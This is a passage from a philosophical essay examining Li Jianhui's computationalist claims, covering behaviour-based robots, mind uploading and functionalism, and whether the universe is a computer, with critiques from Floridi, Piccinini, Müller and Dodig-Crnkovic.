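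### Robots that do not plan

Long before this, Li had written about a rival to the computational picture in a 2003 article on behaviour-based AI, *人工智能的新範式* (A New Paradigm for Artificial Intelligence). It covers the robots of Rodney Brooks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Traditional robots sensed their surroundings, built an internal model, made a plan and then acted, and they were slow and clumsy. Brooks dropped the modelling and planning. His robots ran simple behaviours in parallel, and new layers could override old ones without anyone rewriting the old ones.

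Allen, an early robot, had separate layers for avoiding obstacles, wandering and heading towards distant places. Herbert could pick up soda cans around the laboratory. Genghis, which had six legs and looked like a cockroach, controlled each leg separately with a few rules. It could climb slopes and get over a telephone directory, though it had no programmed instructions for either.

Critics replied that imitating an insect is easy and has little to do with human intelligence. Brooks then began building Cog, a humanoid robot with a torso, arms and moving eyes, which he hoped would have the intelligence of a two-year-old. Li thought experience would have to settle the dispute, but judged that Brooks had so far achieved more in robotics than the traditional school. Li's 2007 article on Brooks also reports some success and some new difficulties. Experience has since favoured neither side entirely,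 because the most capable AI systems are large trained networks that have no bodies and don't work from hand-built models of the world.

Brooks's robots are evidence against detailed internal models, not against computation. Li's article compares the robots' behaviour to a huge finite-state automaton, which is a Turing machine's control table without the tape. It also quotes Brooks as saying that all of Cog's intelligence would rest on computation over sensory information. If Brooks is right, cognitive computationalism must give up representations, at least for simple behaviour, but a weaker computationalism survives.

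Li Qiwei, a psychologist at East China Normal University, went further in *Cognitive Revolution and Second-Generation Cognitive Science* (2008), which addresses the general thesis rather than Li Jianhui's version. Li Qiwei argued that the computer metaphor and neural-network psychology share the basic defect of describing a mind without a body. A second generation of cognitive science would study thinking as bodily and situated, using the mathematics of dynamical systems, in which several quantities change together and continuously affect one another. For example, two pendulums hanging from the same beam keep altering each other's swing without any message passing between them.

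Miłkowski would answer that physical computers also have bodies, that they run in real time even though a Turing machine has only steps, and that some of them are analogue. These points weaken the objection considerably, but they also stretch the word "computation". If any system of interacting quantities counts as a computer, then the pendulums do too.

Li Qiwei also complains that the first generation studied perception, attention, memory and thinking, and mistook this for the study of consciousness. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, describe a deep conviction in the field that consciousness and agency will not fit the framework of Turing machines. That conviction needs an argument, and the usual one is that no mechanism we inspect will ever show us an experience. Miłkowski thinks this would count equally against any physical explanation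 of consciousness. That is true, but it shows only that computationalism shares the problem with its rivals, not that it has solved it.

Li Jianhui came to side with the second generation, at least in part. In the PhilPeople abstract of a 2019 article, Li calls the "transcranial" theory a new revolution in cognitive science and contrasts it with the traditional computational and representational theories. On this theory, thinking depends on the body and its situation, happens through action, and can extend into tools such as a notebook.

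Whether this contradicts computationalism is less clear. Someone doing long division on paper is computing, and part of the computation is on the paper. Turing modelled his machine on such a person. So a computationalist could accept that the mind extends beyond the skull and say that the computation does too. But the theory does threaten the idea that a computer could have the same mind as a brain simply by running the same program, because the program would leave out the body and the notebook.

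### Could someone move into a computer?

Mind uploading would test that idea. Li's 2025 article on the subject distinguishes simulating a brain on a computer from replacing its parts with artificial ones. Either method would give someone immortality only if the result were conscious and the same person. Li finds that the two methods require different versions of functionalism, the view that a mental state such as pain is defined by what it does.

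Role functionalism identifies pain with the role, so being in pain is having some state or other that plays it. Realizer functionalism identifies pain with whatever plays the role, which in us is some kind of neural activity. The difference is like that between the office of mayor and the person who holds it. According to the article, simulation presupposes role functionalism about mental states and an even stronger version about identity, while replacement presupposes realizer functionalism.

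Fu and Li's claim that a brain and a computer can run the same mind equally well is close to role functionalism. The 2025 article treats that as an assumption simulation would need, and its subtitle, "from role functionalism to realizer functionalism", points towards the physical thing that fills the role. This is a real change from 2015. But one can work out what uploading presupposes without rejecting it, and Li was still publishing on the possibility of strong artificial life in 2018. The retreat concerns the mind, and it looks more like adding conditions than recanting.

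Wang, whose argument about dissipation and consciousness also bears on life, is more definite. Wang doesn't cite Li, but argues against functionalism in general, and in particular against the gradual replacement argument, which Wang takes from David Chalmers. In that argument, 1 per cent of Dave's neurons are replaced with chips that do the same job, and he is surely still Dave, and still conscious. After a hundred such replacements nothing biological is left, yet at no step did Dave stop being himself. If his consciousness vanished suddenly, one neuron would have to make the difference, and any choice of neuron seems arbitrary. If it faded, Dave would go on sincerely reporting vivid colours while seeing almost nothing.

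Wang replies that the chips could not do the same job. Consciousness is "mortal computation", a term from Ororbia and Friston for computation that ends when its physical base does. It uses energy to stay away from equilibrium, depends on settings that a particular piece of hardware acquired over its history, and wears out. What a neuron does depends on its chemistry, its blood supply and the cells around it, and a silicon part could match its signals only for a while. A brain also constantly replaces its own material, but Wang regards this as self-maintenance, which preserves the individual structure that outside engineering would destroy. So uploading would be pointless if the upload weren't conscious, and if it were, its consciousness would depend on its own hardware and history and belong to it rather than to the person who hoped to survive.

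Wang's evidence is too weak to support this conclusion. Wang points out that the brain uses much less energy under deep anaesthesia, but this shows only that consciousness and energy use go together in brains, and every working computer uses energy too. The fact that my experience is always mine does not show that only one physical arrangement could produce experience like it. Wang's strongest claim is that the laws of nature rule out a chip that perfectly replaces a neuron, though Wang grants that one is metaphysically possible. This claim is empirical, so better knowledge of neurons, or better chips, could change the answer.

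The argument also doesn't exclude conscious machines. Piccinini observes in *The Resilience of Computationalism* that many objections rest on a feature of neural processes that is supposedly incompatible with computation. Wang's three features, however, belong to a *kind* of computation, and an artificial device might have all of them. Its mind would then depend on its hardware as ours does on the brain, and nobody could save that mind to a disk.

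## Is the universe a computer?

Li's claim about the universe is the largest of the three and has the least direct support. The 2003 article based it on recent work in four fields.

### From four sciences to everything

Each field contributes something different. Sequencing the human genome produced a text of about three billion letters in a four-letter alphabet. DNA computers use molecules to solve problems. In 1994 Leonard Adleman found a route through seven points by letting strands of DNA, which stood for the points and the links between them, join up in a test tube. Artificial life programs such as Tierra get lifelike complexity from short instructions, and AI programs do some of what people do by thinking. An argument from these to Li's conclusion could run as follows:

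1. Cells handle genetic information much as a computer handles a program.
2. Ordinary molecules can carry out computations.
3. Rules running on a computer can produce behaviour like that of living and thinking things.
4. So life and intelligence are computational.
5. So the rest of nature is too, and the universe is one vast computing system.

The last step, to the claim that the universe is a computer, is the weakest. All the evidence comes from organisms and from machines that people built, and none of it concerns stars, rocks or gas. Perhaps Li assumed that whatever is true of the most complicated things in nature is also true of simpler things. That doesn't follow, since animals are more complicated than rocks and digest food, which rocks don't do.

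The DNA computer is also weak evidence that the universe is a computer. Adleman's strands solved a problem because he had decided which strand stood for which point. The experiment shows that chemistry can compute when someone sets it up to, but not whether it computes otherwise.

Li's two slogans, that the book of nature is written in algorithms and that the universe is a vast computing system, are also different claims. The first, like Galileo's version of it, is about the language used to describe nature, and doesn't imply that planets do geometry or run algorithms. The second is about how nature behaves. Dodig-Crnkovic (2012), in *Alan Turing's Legacy*, holds that computation is the way nature behaves as well as a language for describing it. Trzęsicki, in *Perspective on Turing paradigm*, uses nearly the same words as Li's first slogan to describe an aim for science, which is to learn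 how algorithms change the physical and human world. A scientist could adopt that aim without believing that a galaxy computes, whereas the second slogan needs support from physics.

### The computing universe in physics

Konrad Zuse, the German engineer who built an early programmable computer in 1941, suggested in 1967 that the universe computes its own behaviour, possibly as a cellular automaton. The American computer scientist Edward Fredkin developed a similar idea. If they are right, space is a lattice of cells, time advances in discrete steps, and every basic physical quantity has only finitely many values. Motion would look smooth because the steps are too small for present instruments to detect.

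That conflicts with most mainstream physics, though it isn't obviously false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is testable in principle but has no direct evidence, and suggests that its supporters mainly want exact computer models of the world. Richard Feynman was attracted to the idea because it bothered him that, under the laws as physicists understand them, a computer would need infinitely many operations to work out what happens in even a tiny region of space.

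Quantum mechanics is a serious obstacle, because it is hard to see how a classical automaton could reproduce it. Some physicists therefore propose that the universe is a quantum computer. Its basic units, qubits, can be in combinations of 0 and 1, so this version doesn't have to reject continuity. But the proposal may only restate quantum mechanics in new vocabulary, with the same predictions.

Lloyd (2002), in *Computational Capacity of the Universe*, estimated how many operations the universe could have performed and how many bits it could store. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin had proved that a system with average energy E above its lowest state needs a time of at least πħ/2E to move into a fully distinguishable state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Lloyd counted each such change as one operation. Using round figures, he calculated that the energy within the part of the universe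 that could have affected us allows about 10¹⁰² operations a second. The universe has existed for about 3 × 10¹⁷ seconds, so it could have performed some 10¹²⁰ operations. Lloyd estimated its memory by calculating how many distinguishable states there would be if all matter turned into radiation, and got 10⁹⁰ bits, or 10¹²⁰ if gravity can store information too. By comparison, all human-made computers had performed at most about 10³¹ operations in the preceding two years.

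These figures are an upper limit on what a computer made from all the matter in the universe could have done by now, and a lower limit on what a quantum computer would have to do to simulate the whole universe directly. Lloyd considered both readings uncontroversial. He called a third reading, that the universe has actually performed these operations, "more controversial", and introduced it with "if one chooses to regard the Universe as performing a computation". The calculation cannot justify that choice, because it assumes that all physical systems process information. Nor does being able to calculate how many operations the universe could have performed show that it is a computer.

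Lloyd (2013), in *The Universe as Quantum Computer*, went further and wrote that the quantum computational model explains things the ordinary laws of physics do not, such as the universe's mix of order and randomness. This is the right sort of argument, but it would be much stronger with a successful prediction that physicists could not have made without the model.

Stephen Wolfram, whose model of physics is based on simple rules, accepts calling the universe "computational" but denies that anything built it to be a computer (*Are you saying that the universe is a computer?*, 2020).

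### When does a physical system compute?

To say that something computes, we need a rule for matching its physical states to the states of an abstract machine. Call this rule the encoding. For the match to hold, two routes have to give the same result. We can encode the present physical state and take one computational step, or we can let the system change and then encode the state it reaches:

step(encode(p)) = encode(next(p))

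We can encode a push-button lamp's "off" state as 0 and its "on" state as 1. The abstract machine is a NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. If the lamp is off, on the first route we encode its state as 0 and the gate turns that into 1. On the second route, someone presses the button, the lamp comes on, and we encode that as 1. The routes also agree when the lamp starts on, so pressing the button carries out NOT.

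But a rock can pass the same test. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a rock warms in the morning sun from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If the first and third temperatures are encoded as 0 and the others as 1, the rock produces the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, as does a NOT gate whose output is fed back in as its input.

| Rock now | Code | After NOT | Rock next | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
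| T | 0 | 1 | T+1 | 1 |
| T+1 | 1 | 0 | T+2 | 0 |
| T+2 | 0 | 1 | T+3 | 1 |

The third and fifth columns agree in every row, so by this test the rock computed NOT three times. We could just as easily match the four temperatures to four successive states of a chess program. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued more generally in 1988 that every ordinary physical system implements every finite machine that has no inputs or outputs. If Putnam is right, the universe is a computer, but even a pail of water implements every such machine, so we learn nothing about the brain by saying that it computes.

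The usual reply is that matching a single run is not enough. As *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts it, a system doesn't multiply just because we can read 3 × 3 = 9 into it once. It must also be true that other inputs would have produced the right outputs. The rock fails this test because, had a cloud kept it at T for another tick, its code would have stayed at 0, while NOT requires a 1. The lamp passes because it would have changed whenever someone pressed the button. The rock also fails a causal condition, since the sun makes it go to T+1, not the fact that it was at T.

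The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini defends an even stricter, mechanistic condition. A computing system must have parts whose function is to process states according to a rule that is sensitive only to certain differences between those states. Such a system can malfunction, as a calculator does when it shows 3 × 3 = 8, whereas a rock that stays cool has not malfunctioned.

Unlike the rock, the universe plausibly meets the condition that its earlier states cause its later ones. The sun drove the rock's changes, but nothing exists outside the universe to drive its changes. On a purely causal account, the universe therefore performs whatever computation matches its causal structure. This would be true whatever the laws of physics were, so it hardly counts as a discovery. On the mechanistic account, the universe is not a computer unless it has a function, and it is hard to say what that function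 could be.

Even causal conditions on implementation may be too permissive. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) analyse implementation as a match between a physical system and an algorithm, where changing a part of the system has the same effect as changing the matching part of the algorithm. They report a theorem by Sutter and colleagues that, if we allow encodings of any complexity, then under modest assumptions a neural network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it that could fit inside the network. The encodings are so contorted that Sutter's team had great difficulty finding them in practice. Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept such matches as implementation, but they think a good explanation should also help us predict what a system will do in new cases.

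In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) conclude that computation always depends on an observer, even on mechanistic accounts, because the physical facts don't determine where a system ends or which of its states count as different. They are right that someone has to choose these things, but once we have decided to call "off" 0, that choice doesn't determine whether pressing the button turns on the lamp. The choice is a bigger problem for the claim that the universe is a computer, because any physical difference could be used in an encoding and there is no user or purpose that would give a reason to prefer one encoding over another.

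### Floridi, Piccinini and Müller

The best-known philosophical attacks on the computing universe address the general thesis rather than Li. In *Against digital ontology* (2008), Luciano Floridi rejects the view that reality is ultimately digital and the universe equivalent to a Turing machine. He argues that "digital" and "analogue" describe ways of presenting reality, which depend on the features an observer picks out. Pouring sand looks like a liquid from across a building site, but like separate grains in the hand. In a blog post on the article, Floridi credits Kant with showing that it is meaningless to ask whether the world in itself is digital or analogue. Floridi still holds that reality is ultimately structure, a view he calls an informational ontology.

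The argument is open to doubt. Someone could reply that sand really consists of grains, however it looks from a distance. Berto and Tagliabue (2014), in *The world is either digital or analogue*, raise three difficulties for Floridi. Fresco and Staines (2024), in *A revised attack on computational ontology*, argue that Floridi has not shown that only our descriptions are digital or analogue, though they too reject the idea that reality is a deterministic, discrete computing system. If Floridi is wrong, Zuse's hypothesis is meaningful, but it still lacks evidence.

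Piccinini raises objections that do not depend on Kant. One is that a galaxy fits too many computational descriptions. Astronomers can model it with large or small cells, long or short time steps, and different rules. If fitting a description is enough for computing, the galaxy performs all these computations at once, which is not what we mean when we say that a laptop is sorting a list. A defender can reply that only the description at the most basic physical level counts. But this reply assumes that such a level exists and has an exact computational description, which is the hypothesis that needed evidence.

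Critics object that calling the brain a computer explains little if gravel is one too. Defenders answer that the explanation comes from *which* computation a thing performs. This answer protects computational psychology from the objection, but it leaves the claim that everything computes explaining nothing.

In *Pancomputationalism*, Vincent Müller (2014) asks what it could mean to say that a ball's bouncing is all computation. It might mean that bouncing is nothing more than computing. In that case, Müller argues, anything that performed the same computation would be the same physical process, and a computer model of a hurricane would produce a hurricane. A pancomputationalist could reply that the computer's electrons perform a different and much larger computation, so the two processes are not the same. This is a fair reply, though it again requires a way to decide which level of description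 counts.

Or the remark might mean that computation gives a complete description of the ball. Müller replies that a formal description does not determine which computation is being performed. His example is the string 000110111001, read as four pairs of inputs followed by four outputs. If the digits have their usual values, the output is 1 whenever the two inputs match. But if 0 stands for one and 1 for zero, the same string describes adding the two inputs without carrying.

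Müller does accept the remark as a useful metaphor, but metaphors can mislead. The physicist Ken Wharton, whom the magazine Reason quotes in *Physicist*, objects that people solve physics problems by calculating a later state from a starting one, and then assume that the universe must work that way too.

### Li and Xia turn to natural computation

In the abstract of their 2018 article, Li and Xia name Floridi and Piccinini as the leading critics of the idea of a computing universe. They attribute the problems to early versions of the idea, which relied on Turing's model, and consider Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic's "info-computationalism" a new and indispensable defence. In this account, the universe is a network of agents that forms through exchanges of information at different levels of organisation.

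In this theory, information is structure, and computation is any process that changes it. Dodig-Crnkovic and Giovagnoli (2012), in *Computing Nature*, contrast the Turing machine, which works in isolation on its input until it stops, with natural computation, which models interaction. Natural computation can be continuous and need not end with an answer. In 1952, Turing proposed that reacting chemicals could produce the spots and stripes on animals' skin. Dodig-Crnkovic says that the chemicals compute the pattern, a claim Turing did not make.

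The change largely avoids Floridi's objection, which was to a digital universe equivalent to a Turing machine. Dodig-Crnkovic even takes Floridi's informational ontology as half of the theory and adds computation as the other half. Dodig-Crnkovic says that describing the world only as information is like describing a verb with a noun.

A broader definition of computation makes the complaint about gravel worse, because even more things then compute in the same sense as a laptop. Müller pressed the point in Dodig-Crnkovic and Müller (2009), *A Dialogue Concerning Two World Systems*, asking "Why call it computing?" if the new processes aren't digital. Dodig-Crnkovic answered that the broader definition generalises present-day computation to any manipulation of symbols or physical objects that follows physical or logical laws.

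Under that definition, a stone rolling downhill computes because it follows the law of gravity. "The universe computes" then means that the universe changes in a lawful way, which almost everyone believed before there were computers. Dodig-Crnkovic also requires a model that makes the process predictable. This might exclude wholly lawless events, but physics hardly deals with those. The wider definition therefore makes the claim that the universe is a computer easier to defend, but removes most of its original meaning.

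Dodig-Crnkovic would dispute this. When Müller asks in the dialogue what evidence would count against the theory, Dodig-Crnkovic defends it as a research programme that should be judged by how productive it is, and compares it with atomism, which was also a theory of everything. The comparison is good, but it sets a high standard, because atomism made definite predictions, for instance about the proportions in which elements combine. The benefits Dodig-Crnkovic lists are mostly hopes, such as bringing separate sciences together, understanding life and mind, and building better computers.

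Natural computation is a meaningful idea in biology. Its supporters ask whether a system's response is adequate, instead of Turing's question of whether a procedure halts. An immune system can miss a virus or attack the body's own cells, so it makes sense to say that it processed the information wrongly. Fusion in a star cannot go right or wrong in this sense. The idea therefore works best for organisms, where Li began, and loses this meaning when Li and Xia extend it to everything. Calling the parts of the universe "agents" does not restore that meaning unless a star can do better or worse at something.

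### A method or a worldview?

Chinese-language writers have approached these questions in several ways, mostly without discussing whether the universe computes. Gao and Hao, who write about "algorithmism" in general and do not mention Li in their abstract, describe it as a new form of rationalism built on abstraction, calculation and reductionism. Li would probably accept the rationalist ancestry, since Fu and Li traced the computational mind to Pythagoras. The charge of reductionism fits Zuse's universe, where everything reduces to cells and a rule, better than the 2018 version, because Dodig-Crnkovic denies that the properties of a complex system follow from its parts alone. Gao and Hao's main concern seems to be how algorithms influence people's thinking and values, a social question that does not depend on what the universe is made of. They want to reconcile algorithmism with humanism.

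The work on Turing bears more directly on Li and Xia's revision. *Alan Turing's Legacy* treats Turing machines as only a part of the devices that process information, as Newton's theory of gravitation is a special case of Einstein's. But physicists had observations that Newton's theory got wrong, whereas *为什么是图灵？* reports no evidence of any natural process more powerful than a Turing machine. It adds that even if one were found, the Turing machine would remain the strongest *mechanical* computing device. Such a process would be a remarkable discovery about nature, but we would still have to decide whether to call it computation. *什么是计算?* credits the theory of computation with drawing boundaries for our thinking about almost every problem, but the theory describes what procedures can do and does not yet explain what the world consists of.

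Li Quanmin and Gao Jun (2024), in *计算哲学的反思与展望* (Reflections and Prospects on Computational Philosophy), propose a more modest use for computation. They describe computational philosophy as a way of working on philosophical problems with computational ideas and tools. In their view, it is not a new branch of philosophy, and it shares its basic aims with analytic philosophy. For example, a philosopher might simulate a community of scientists to find out whether they reach the truth sooner when they share every result or when some of them work alone. Other people can then check how good the simulation is. Li Jianhui started from a similar position in 2001, treating the computer as a new instrument for studying nature.

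The method also works outside philosophy. In *从比特币看经济理论中的计算问题* (Computation in Economic Theory, Seen from Bitcoin), the economist Xie Zhigang treats thinking and deciding as computation to study how the users of a currency come to agree on it. He distinguishes simple from complex computation to temper what he calls "strong computationalism". His analysis could succeed or fail even if no one knew whether galaxies compute.
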